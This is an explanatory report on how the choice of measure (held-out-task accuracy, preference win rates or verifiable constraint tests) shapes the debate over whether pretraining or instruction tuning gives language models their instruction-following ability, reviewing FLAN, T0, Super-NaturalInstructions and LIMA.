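# How the choice of instruction-following measure affects the dispute over pretraining and instruction tuning

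## The two positions and the three measures

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them mostly by giving instructions, such as to translate or summarise a text or write an email. Developers build the models in stages, and since the early 2020s researchers have disagreed about which stage gives a model the ability to follow instructions. One group gives much of the credit to the tuning that comes late in development, and the other gives nearly all of it to the much longer first stage. The two groups have mostly used different measures of success, which may explain a good part of the disagreement.

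### How a model comes to follow instructions

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run web pages, textbooks, academic papers and computer code through the model and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. A model that has been pretrained but not tuned to answer requests is a base model. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) says that a base model optimises "linguistic plausibility". It produces a likely continuation of the text so far, and its training objective has no separate term for correctness.

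A likely continuation of a request is often not an answer to it. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Google's base model LaMDA-PT. Given the sentence "The dog runs." and a request to translate it into French, the model continued with "The dog runs after the cat". A model may also continue a question with more questions, because training text contains lists of questions (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025). Even a wrong answer can be a faithful continuation, because textbooks sometimes print a mistaken solution on purpose and then explain the mistake. Chan and colleagues found such passages in a public pretraining corpus.

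LaMDA-PT could still translate when its prompt included examples. If a prompt contains five English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a sixth English sentence, continuing the pattern means translating the sixth. Wei and colleagues report that the model scored 31.5 BLEU on a standard English-to-French test with five such examples and 11.2 with none, where BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. Researchers still use examples to work around this limitation of base models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that base models do not reliably follow instructions given without examples, and so puts three worked question-and-answer pairs before each test question. The gap between 11.2 and 31.5 illustrates the dispute. On one reading, the base model already had the ability to translate, but a request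 without examples failed to elicit it. On the other, the ability that matters is doing the task without examples, and the base model largely lacked it.

Instruction tuning, the usual way to close the gap, is supervised training on pairs of instructions and good responses. The model still learns by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but Chan and colleagues note that the data now come as pairs, special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and only errors on the response are used to adjust the weights. Because the text after the assistant's marker is always a successful response in such data, a successful response becomes the most plausible text to write after that marker.

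Many developers then add preference optimisation, which is training on judgements of which of two responses is better. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built from the base model GPT-3. OpenAI first instruction-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Hired labellers then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained InstructGPT to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) drop the reward model and train directly on the pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Post-training covers all changes to the weights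 after pretraining, including instruction tuning and preference optimisation.

The boundary between pretraining and instruction tuning has become less clear since the dispute began. Many developers now add a midtraining phase, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training. This phase often includes data formatted as instructions, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models include such data. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its whole training pipeline, describes doing this in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It put instruction data and worked reasoning into a 100-billion-token midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training, and it still calls the result a base model. LaMDA-PT itself had dialogue in its pretraining data.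 When someone reports that a base model follows instructions fairly well, it matters which base model they used, because a recent one may owe some of that ability to training that is effectively instruction tuning.

### The two positions

The multitask-tuning view goes back to two papers from 2021. Wei and colleagues rewrote 62 existing research datasets as instructions (for example, to say whether a film review is positive or negative) and tuned LaMDA-PT on the mixture to produce FLAN. They proposed that a model trained to perform tasks described in instructions would learn to follow instructions, even for tasks it had not seen. They reported a substantial improvement on kinds of task left out of the tuning.

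In the other paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) started from an explanation that favours pretraining. According to this explanation, a model implicitly learns many tasks by learning to predict text. Training on a web forum, for example, would teach it the structure of question answering. They asked whether explicit training on many tasks could produce the same generalisation directly. They concluded that it could, using a tuned model called T0 that was about one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3.

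Neither paper dismisses pretraining. Sanh and colleagues suggest that much of what base models can do on request comes from tasks that already appear in pretraining text, such as web pages of trivia questions with their answers. They make the empirical claim that tuning on many prompted tasks improves performance on tasks held out from the tuning, but they do not try to explain why phrasing tasks as prompts helps.

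*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the opposing position the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (roughly what this report calls post-training) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already produce many kinds of text, including helpful answers, and tuning trains it to produce those. *LIMA* draws the corollary that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model if tuning mostly teaches style, and tests this with 1,000 examples and a comparison in which people chose between responses.

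If the hypothesis is true, few examples should suffice, but finding that few examples suffice would not prove the hypothesis. A small set might teach something new, and a larger set might still add abilities that the test in use does not detect. The word "sufficiently" in the original statement of the corollary also needs a stated purpose, since a thousand examples may be plenty for producing responses that people like but too few for something else.

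The two positions are partly compatible, since someone could believe both that pretraining supplies nearly all the knowledge and that broad tuning makes it available on request for unfamiliar tasks. They differ on the effect of additional tuning. On the multitask-tuning view, adding new kinds of task to the mixture should keep improving performance on tasks outside it, whereas on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the gains should mostly stop once the model has learned how to answer.

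### The three measures

**Held-out-task accuracy**, used to evaluate FLAN and T0, is the percentage of items a model answers correctly on kinds of tasks left out of its tuning. The model gets an instruction but no worked examples, and each item has a known right answer. For tasks with a fixed list of options, Sanh and colleagues count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

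LIMA and InstructGPT use **preference win rate**, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The judge is either a person or another language model. LIMA also let judges answer that neither response was significantly better.

**Verifiable constraint tests** were the last of the three measures to appear. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) took ordinary requests and added instructions that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on capital letters. The score is the percentage of instructions the model followed, or the percentage of prompts in which it followed every instruction.

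### One request, scored three ways

The following example is invented. Suppose that sentiment classification was left out of tuning, and that two models receive this request:

> Classify this film review as positive or negative, and explain why in exactly two lowercase sentences. Review: "Gorgeous photography, a fine cast, and I still walked out after an hour."

The right label is negative, because the reviewer left. The first model gives a terse reply:

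> Negative: the reviewer left early.

The second gives a fluent one:

This review is positive because the writer praises the gorgeous photography and the fine cast, which suggests that the film had a great deal to offer.

Accuracy depends only on the label, so the terse reply scores one out of one and the fluent reply zero. (T0's procedure would not use the replies. It would compare the probabilities each model assigns to "positive" and "negative", and the example assumes that the more probable label is the one the model wrote.) On the constraint test, the terse reply fails both checks because it contains a capital letter and has one sentence instead of the requested two. The fluent reply passes both despite its wrong label, which the program does not check.

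The win rate depends on who judges the replies. For example, six of ten judges might prefer the fluent reply because it includes an explanation and follows the requested format, three might prefer the terse reply because it is correct, and one might have no preference.

| Measure | Terse reply | Fluent reply | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out-task accuracy | 1 of 1 correct | 0 of 1 correct | Terse |
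| Preference win rate | 3 of 10 judges | 6 of 10 judges | Fluent |
| Verifiable constraint test | 0 of 2 constraints | 2 of 2 constraints | Fluent |

More careful judges might all check the label and choose the terse reply, but the measures would still conflict. Accuracy and the constraint test give the two replies opposite rankings, so a clear preference for either reply will contradict one of those two scores.

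A single prompt can't show how often the measures rank models differently, but published scores include such cases. Ettinger and colleagues report knowledge, constraint and chat results separately for a range of models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, DeepSeek's R1 at 32 billion parameters scores 88.0 and Google's Gemma 3 at 27 billion scores 74.6. Gemma leads by 85.4 to 78.7 on the constraint test IFEval, and by 65.5 to 26.2 on AlpacaEval 2, a win-rate test with a model judge. Which model looks better can therefore depend heavily on the measure. The comparison can't show whether pretraining or tuning is responsible, because the two models differ in both, and MMLU is a knowledge and reasoning benchmark rather than a set of tasks held out from tuning.

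The measures also tend to be applied to different kinds of requests. FLAN's tuning and test data came from academic datasets, many of which involve choosing among fixed options. Ouyang and colleagues sorted customer prompts by use and found that 3.5 per cent were classification and 45.6 per cent were open-ended generation. Two researchers could therefore both say they study instruction following when one is thinking of instructions like "does the first sentence imply the second?" and the other of instructions like "write a short story about a bear at the beach".

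### What the disagreement might be about

The choice of measure matters because the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that tuning mainly teaches format rather than capability. Writing two lowercase sentences seems to be a matter of format, so a large gain on a constraint test after tuning need not count against the hypothesis. A supporter of the multitask-tuning view could reply that obeying an arbitrary new constraint on request is a useful capability. Gains in held-out-task accuracy are also ambiguous. The tuned model may have acquired a new ability, or it may now show on request an ability that the base model showed only when given examples.

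Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call these two readings elicitation and creation. Elicitation raises the probability of a behaviour that the pretrained model could already produce in practice, while creation makes a new behaviour achievable in practice. They argue that a higher score alone does not show which has happened, and they think that many forms of instruction following and format control can count as elicitation. The result of their test still depends on the evaluation and on how many attempts the base model gets. For example, a base model that translates correctly once in a hundred tries would count as having the ability if it were allowed many attempts, but not if it were allowed only a few.

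Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, locate part of the trouble in the hypothesis itself, which leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined. Supporters have pointed variously to small training sets, to small changes in the weights and to prompts that need no training at all. Critics have taken the same words to imply that performance should level off after very little tuning, and have objected when it did not. The proposed repair is to ask how short a program can be if it has access to the pretrained model and must reach a chosen level of performance on a task. In symbols, this length is

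$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, P for a program, P<sub>θ</sub> for that program with access to the weights, and δ for the required score on task T. If the length is small for many tasks that would otherwise need a long program, the hypothesis holds for those tasks. A task, on this definition, includes its scoring function. Change the scoring from correct labels to judges' preferences and it becomes a different task, for which the answer may be different.

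"Tuning adds a substantial ability to follow instructions" and "tuning adds little beyond format" could both be true if each claim relies on a different measure. The two sides would then disagree about what "following instructions" means. If the claims still conflict when a single measure is applied to the same models, the disagreement is about the models themselves.

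## Accuracy on academic tasks left out of tuning

Most of the early evidence for the multitask-tuning view comes from the accuracy of FLAN and T0 on held-out tasks. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,616 tasks in *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*. The measured gain from tuning depends on how the base model is prompted and how replies are scored. Some of the gain comes from learning what an answer should look like.

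### How researchers build the measure

Researchers group existing datasets by type of task and leave every dataset of one type out of tuning. One common type is natural language inference, in which a model determines whether one sentence follows from another. Leaving out only one dataset would be a weaker test, because a model tuned on six inference datasets has already been trained on the task in the seventh.

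Wei and colleagues sorted FLAN's 62 datasets into 12 clusters and tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out of tuning. When they tested inference, they also left out paraphrase detection, since two sentences that mean the same thing also follow from each other. Sanh and colleagues tuned one model and left out four task types at once: inference, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion and word-sense disambiguation. They kept paraphrase data in the mixture because they checked two inference datasets by hand and found almost no entailed sentences that were also paraphrases. They acknowledge that the boundaries between task types are fuzzy. Some question-answering data in a tuning mixture may consist of coreference questions under another name, so a task type that was left out may still be partly covered in tuning.

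The next step is to write instructions. Wei and colleagues wrote ten short templates per dataset, such as "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" Sanh and colleagues collected prompts from 36 contributors and encouraged variety. One of their paraphrase prompts is written as if by a website administrator asking whether two posts ask the same thing and can be merged. The instructions in Super-NaturalInstructions are much longer, averaging 57 words, and usually come with worked examples. Wang and colleagues put two such examples in the prompt by default, so their test departs from the usual rule that the model sees only an instruction.

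Researchers then score the answers in one of three ways:

- **Label choice**, used for T0, takes the allowed answer to which the model gives the highest probability. The model does not have to write anything, so it cannot lose marks for format. One weakness is that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", which lowers the score of the word "yes" itself. Wei and colleagues therefore listed the options in FLAN's prompts.
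- **Exact match** requires the model to write the reference answer and nothing else. "Yes, it does" fails if the reference is "yes".
- **ROUGE-L** gives partial credit for overlap with a reference text.

In its usual balanced form, ROUGE-L is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where m and n are the numbers of words in the reference and the reply, and L is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "the reviewer disliked the film". The reply "the reviewer really disliked it" shares three words in order and scores 6/10, or 0.6. The reply "the reviewer liked the film" shares four and scores 0.8, although it is wrong.

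Such errors may average out over many tasks. Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate several models' replies against the reference answers, and each model's rating correlated almost perfectly with its ROUGE-L score (0.998). They warn that ROUGE-L is less reliable for tasks such as error correction, where a model can score highly by copying the input.

### What the three projects found

With the template that did best on development data, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples, despite having fewer parameters (137 billion against 175 billion). Its gains over its base model varied widely. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 41.8 to 77.4 per cent. On seven commonsense and coreference tasks, many of which amount to finishing a sentence, FLAN beat its base model on only three. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning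 does not help when the task is already next-token prediction and an instruction would be redundant.

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Its base model was an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. On the inference dataset RTE, the base model's median accuracy across prompts was 51.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. T0's median was 81.2 per cent. The gain was smaller on the first round of ANLI, a harder inference dataset, where accuracy rose from 32.9 to 44.7 per cent.

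For Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues set aside 154 tasks from 12 categories, 119 of them in English. They tuned T5 on 757 other English tasks to make a model called Tk-Instruct, and scored free-text replies with ROUGE-L:

| Method | ROUGE-L on 119 English tasks |
|---|---|
| T5 tuned on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |
| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 |
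| T0 | 32.3 |
| T5, untuned | 30.2 |
| Copying the output of an example in the prompt | 28.5 |

Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT with a sixteenth of the parameters, although people have preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of models tuned on the FLAN and T0 data. The comparison could favour either model, because Tk-Instruct was trained on prompts in the same layout as the test, and Wang and colleagues could not check whether InstructGPT's private training data overlapped with the test tasks. In the same comparison, untuned T5 scored less than two points above a method that ignores the question.

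In all three projects, adding tasks or datasets to the tuning mixture generally improved performance on the held-out tasks. FLAN's average was still rising when Wei and colleagues had added all seven available clusters, though the sentiment cluster contributed little. In Super-NaturalInstructions, the score rose by about the same amount each time the number of tuning tasks doubled, while extra examples stopped helping at about 64 per task. The multitask-tuning view predicts this pattern.

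The evidence on model size is less consistent. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and found that tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but hurt it at 8 billion and below. They suggest that learning about 40 tasks may use up a small model's capacity. If this pattern held generally, broad tuning would help only models that had already had large-scale pretraining, which would support the pretraining side even on the measure its opponents use.

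The 8-billion-parameter threshold is probably specific to FLAN's models and data. Sanh and colleagues found gains at 3 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues found that performance rose steadily with size across T5 models of up to 11 billion. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from FLAN's because their prompts were more varied and because T5 had first learned to fill in missing words, a different pretraining objective. Small models may still benefit less reliably, however. In Sanh and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, median accuracy on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story, rose from 48.9 to 85.1, but on six of the eleven datasets it changed by less than one point.

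### What the base model was asked

The gain from instruction tuning is the tuned model's score minus the base model's, and the base model's score can change greatly with the prompt. Wei and colleagues explain in an appendix that FLAN's instruction prompts worked poorly for the untuned model, which scored near zero on most generation tasks. They therefore gave it prompts written for GPT-3, which resemble text that a model might naturally continue. One such prompt, for natural language inference, ends with "true, false, or neither? answer:", so the likely next words are an answer.

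This choice made the reported gain smaller. If both models had received FLAN's instructions, nearly all of FLAN's score on most generation tasks would have counted as gain. Because each model received a type of prompt that suited it, the gain reflects whether the model can do the task more than whether it responds to a plain request. The comparison may still underrate the base model, because Wei and colleagues did not adapt the GPT-3 prompts to LaMDA-PT.

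Adding examples to the base model's prompt shows how much further its score could rise. The FLAN scores below are averages over instruction templates.

| Dataset and score | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen, sentence writing (ROUGE-L) | 3.2 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| SST-2, sentiment (accuracy) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
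| TriviaQA, general knowledge (exact match) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| MRPC, paraphrase (accuracy) | 53.7 | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| ANLI round 1, inference (accuracy) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

On the first four datasets, ten or fewer examples took the base model to within about a point of FLAN. The published table repeats some of CommonGen's base-model figures for another dataset, so one of those rows may contain a copying error. With examples, the base model improved similarly on two similar datasets, from 4.9 to 41.1 on E2ENLG and from 11.8 to 56.5 on WebNLG, while FLAN without examples scored only 37.0 and 43.4. Tuning seems to have had much the same effect as the examples, which favours the elicitation reading that the base model could already do these tasks.

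Giving the base model examples, however, did not close the gap on the paraphrase task MRPC and did not help on the inference task ANLI, so tuning may have added something on these tasks. The evidence is suggestive at best, because FLAN's prompts also listed the possible answers and the base model's context window limited how many examples it could receive.

Sanh and colleagues made the opposite choice about the baseline and gave T0 and its base model identical prompts. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, T0 scored 90.8 and FLAN 90.6. Their base models scored 55.0 and 90.0, so the reported gain was 36 points for T0 and less than one for FLAN. On RTE, the gains were 29 points and 5. LaMDA-PT was also much larger than T5, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. But someone who looked only at the gains could draw opposite conclusions from the two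 papers about how much tuning adds.

Wording mattered for other models too. Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 on RTE with ten prompts. The prompt GPT-3's developers used gave 58.8 per cent accuracy, while the other nine had a median of 53.0 per cent, close to guessing. Instructions can lower even a tuned model's accuracy. T0's median on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion set, was 33.7 per cent with instructions and rose to 57.9 per cent when Sanh and colleagues removed them.

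### How much of the gain is output format

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, compared a 770-million-parameter T5, instruction-tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions, with a baseline that guesses at random from the labels allowed for each classification task. The baseline got 42.6 per cent of answers exactly right.

Before tuning, 27 per cent of the model's answers on these tasks were allowed labels, and 12.78 per cent were correct. After tuning on a single instance of each training task, 97 per cent were allowed labels and 43 per cent were correct, the same as random guessing. With 200 instances per task, 52 per cent were correct. About 30 points of the 39-point rise therefore brought the model up to the level of random guessing, and about 9 points went beyond it.

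Dividing correct answers by well-formed ones gives a rough accuracy of 47 per cent before tuning (12.78/27) and 44 per cent after tuning on one instance per task (43/97). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the few questions that the untuned model answered in the right form may have been easier than the rest. Still, they don't suggest that this first step of tuning made the model better at choosing between labels.

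On exact match, part of the gain credited to tuning may come from learning the output format. This complicates the case for the multitask-tuning view, because the superficial alignment hypothesis is that tuning teaches format. If a model learns to write "yes" or "no" instead of a rambling continuation, it improves on held-out tasks, and both sides can cite the improvement as support.

The result is limited because random guessing makes sense for classification and multiple choice but not for writing a summary, and because the model matched the guessing baseline only when it had very little tuning data. Kung and Peng also tested no model above 7 billion parameters. When they tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on the same collection, it reached 59.2 per cent, well above guessing.

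The objection is also weaker when models are scored by label choice, because every answer is then an allowed label. T0's rise from 51.8 to 81.2 on RTE cannot come from learning to write valid labels, since its base model chose between the same two options. But tuning might still do little more than remove a bias toward one label. A base model that gives "yes" a higher probability than "no" on every question will score at chance even if it has the relevant knowledge.

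The scoring rule can change which tuned model scores higher. T0 got 34.0 per cent of the classification answers in Super-NaturalInstructions exactly right, which is worse than guessing, and only 65 per cent of its answers were allowed labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the allowed labels, its score rose to 51.3 per cent. A small Tk-Instruct model, tuned on ten instances per task, rose only from 44.3 to 47.1 per cent under the same restriction, so T0 overtook it. This suggests that T0's poor result in Wang and colleagues' table is due in large part to the format of its answers. It does not show that T0's tuning data were better, because T0 is a much larger model.

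### Whether the instruction makes a difference

A model could do well on a held-out task without using the instruction, if the rest of the prompt shows what the task is. Wei and colleagues tested this by tuning LaMDA-PT on the same data with the instructions removed. FLAN, the version tuned with instructions, averaged 55.2 across four held-out clusters. A version that saw only the name of the task and dataset, in both tuning and testing, averaged 47.0. Instructions in ordinary language therefore added 8.2 points, but the names alone were enough to reach most of FLAN's score.

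Kung and Peng cut the task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions down to a list of allowed labels, and removed them entirely for generation tasks. Models tuned and tested this way scored almost as well as models with full definitions. However, the prompts still contained two worked examples, from which a model could infer the task. Wang and colleagues found that definitions help much less when the prompt includes examples. Replacing a short task name with a full definition raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 21.2 to 45.0 when there were no examples. Adding the definition to a prompt that already had two examples raised it only from 49.3 to 54.3. Models do use information in the definitions, though some of it is presumably the list of labels.

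Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, used a more direct test. They took pairs of sentences suited to inference and placed various instructions between them. Some instructions asked for inference, some were irrelevant (such as a remark about city zoning), and some were misleading because they asked for another task, such as judging whether the first passage was in French. For the misleading instructions, they chose sentences for which the two tasks had opposite answers, so a yes or no showed which task the respondent had done. They kept responses from 504 people, each of whom saw one test item before any others, and gave the same items to four models.

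People mostly did what the misleading instructions asked. T0++ (a version of T0 tuned on more datasets) and Flan-T5 (a later Google model) tended to do inference anyway, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied widely between instructions. People and models responded similarly to irrelevant instructions. Given a remark about Middle English, people gave the inference answer 79 per cent of the time and the models between 67 and 83 per cent. Success with an irrelevant instruction is therefore not evidence of a defect specific to models.

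The results for T0++ matter most here because its tuning left out inference. It scored high on inference, which shows that it could do the task without examples, but it often gave the same kind of answer when asked for something else. Accuracy on held-out tasks would not reveal this, because the tests normally pair each item with an instruction for the right task. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) still attributes FLAN-style results to models "understanding the instruction", but accuracy alone cannot establish that.

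Webson and colleagues used inference as the only underlying task, which they note may be an unusually natural default. They also could not explain why GPT-4 did better, because OpenAI had disclosed little about its training.

### Held-out tasks since 2025

Researchers still use these datasets, but seldom to test whether tuning creates a general ability to follow instructions. *SkillSmith* (Dery, Tjandra and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions to test whether a language model can combine existing skills into new weights for a target task. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) trains on up to 1,000 samples from each of 15 tasks in the same collection, so those tasks are no longer held out. *SUPERNOVA* (Suvarna, Phan and colleagues, 2026) turns natural-instruction datasets into material for reinforcement learning and measures success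 on benchmarks outside the training data, including BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

Work on instruction following now tends to hold out types of constraint from training, rather than types of academic task. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) tests generalisation on benchmarks whose constraints differ from those in training, including benchmarks for writing, agent tasks and multi-turn conversation. It reports gains of 6.1 points on AgentIF and 7.3 on MultiChallenge for an 8-billion-parameter model. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) takes the same approach and separately uses benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro to check that general abilities have not declined.

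One likely reason for the change is that the original design requires researchers to know which tasks a model has been trained on. That was feasible for FLAN and T0, whose developers chose the tuning mixture. It is much harder when the tuning data are private, or when a base model such as Olmo 3's was already trained on instruction data during midtraining.

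## Preference win rates judged by people and by models

Held-out-task accuracy can only be measured when every item has a right answer, but many chatbot requests, such as asking for a travel plan, have no single correct one. Preference win rates can score replies to these requests, and they provide the best-known evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### Calculating a win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate of a model m over a baseline model b as

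$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,f(z_m, z_b, x)\,]$$

where x is a prompt, z<sub>m</sub> and z<sub>b</sub> are the two replies, and f is the judge's verdict: 1 if m's reply is better and 0 if b's is. A model judge can also give a probability in between. The symbol 𝔼<sub>x</sub> means the average over prompts. A model compared with itself scores 50, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30 into 70.

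Researchers also have to decide how to count ties, and the choice can change the score a great deal. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, showed people pairs of replies to 100 prompts and let them answer "same". One reply in each pair came from the base model Mistral-7B with a specially written prompt, and the other from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the tuned version that its developer released. People preferred the prompted base model 20.0 per cent of the time and the tuned model 8.9 per cent, and called the other 71.1 per cent ties. Those verdicts give four different pairs of scores:

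| Treatment of ties | Prompted base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Count only wins | 20.0 | 8.9 |
| Count a tie as half a win | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| Leave ties out | 69.2 | 30.8 |
| Count a tie as a success | 91.1 | 80.0 |

The base model is ahead in every row, but "wins 20 per cent of the time" and "does at least as well 91 per cent of the time" give very different impressions. The two middle rows are the only ones where a score of 50 means equality.

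To turn many comparisons into one ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each language model i a strength s<sub>i</sub> and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

A program then finds the strengths that best fit the recorded results. If A beats B two times in three, and B beats C two times in three, the formula predicts that A beats C four times in five. The formula can therefore rank models that were never compared directly, but it assumes that one number can describe each model. A model that writes better code but worse letters than another does not fit that assumption. Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the better reply, publishes its results on the Elo scale used in chess. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of the time.

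A win rate also depends on the prompts, the opponent and the judge. AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 instructions that resemble what users typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot, and GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later version of the Mistral base model, given Lin and colleagues' prompt, won 8.2 per cent of the time on this test. The base model did better than its opponent in one test and far worse in the other, and most of the difference probably comes from the change of opponent.

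### LIMA's human comparison

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA by tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, without preference optimisation. They took 400 of the pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They kept the prompts varied and the responses uniform in style.

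They tested LIMA on 300 other prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by one group of authors. A different group had written most of the training prompts that did not come from existing sources. The two groups had been in contact, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the data show some shared assumptions. The five opponents, sampled in April 2023, were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard, OpenAI's DaVinci003 and a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. Crowd workers read one reply from LIMA and one from an opponent, and chose the one they preferred or neither.

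On a shared set of 50 comparisons, pairs of human judges agreed 78 to 82 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 78 to 79 per cent of the time, counting half a point when only one of the two judges called a tie. Two judges choosing at random between the first response, the second response and a tie would score about 56 per cent. The agreement is therefore above chance, though the judges' tastes may still differ.

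Human judges found LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's on 43 per cent of prompts and GPT-4's significantly better on the other 57 per cent. They found LIMA's reply at least as good as Claude's on 46 per cent of prompts, Bard's on 58 per cent and DaVinci003's on 65 per cent, and they also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca. If each tie counted as half a win instead of a full one, LIMA's score against GPT-4 would be between 21.5 per cent, if all 43 points were ties, and 43 per cent, if none were. When GPT-4 was the judge, it chose LIMA's reply over its own 19 per cent of the time.

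Some of these comparisons support the superficial alignment hypothesis more than others. Alpaca 65B has the same base model as LIMA and was tuned on 52 times as many examples, so LIMA's advantage over it is good evidence that the number of examples affects judges' preferences less than the examples' quality or variety does. The other four models had different base models, so comparing LIMA with them cannot separate the effects of pretraining and tuning. LIMA was not compared with untuned LLaMA, so the experiment does not show how much the 1,000 examples added.

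Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's replies without comparing them with other models' replies. Of these, 12 per cent failed to meet the prompt's requirements and 50 per cent were excellent. On 20 prompts with no similar example in the training data, 20 per cent of replies failed and 45 per cent were excellent. They conclude that LIMA generalises well. Supporters of the multitask-tuning view would also expect this, because LIMA's thousand deliberately varied training prompts are a small multitask mixture.

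### More examples and different examples

If tuning mostly teaches style, adding more examples should soon stop helping. Zhou and colleagues tested this by tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on increasingly large samples of Stack Exchange answers that they had filtered for quality. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the model's replies from 1 to 6, and the average grade stayed roughly flat as the data grew 16-fold.

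The flat curve is compatible with both positions, because the grading scale could hide some kinds of improvement and the added examples all came from one source. A reply earns a 5 if it is complete, detailed and insightful but poorly organised, and a 6 requires explicit headings, bullet points or numbered lists. None of the scale's six descriptions mentions accuracy, so a model that learned to make fewer factual errors might get the same grade as before. The multitask-tuning view predicts gains from new kinds of task, and Wang and colleagues had already found in Super-NaturalInstructions that extra examples of the same tasks soon stop helping.

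The kind of data did make a difference. With 2,000 examples from each source, the model tuned on varied Stack Exchange questions scored higher than one tuned on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the score by half a point. Zhou and colleagues warn that the two websites may differ in ways other than variety.

The largest effect came when Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn dialogues to LIMA's fine-tuning data. The original examples all had a single turn, and in 6 of 10 live conversations LIMA failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. With the new version, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. (Adding six examples of structured answers had a similar effect on requests for a particular structure.) Zhou and colleagues believe that so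 few dialogues could only have brought out an ability the model already had from pretraining.

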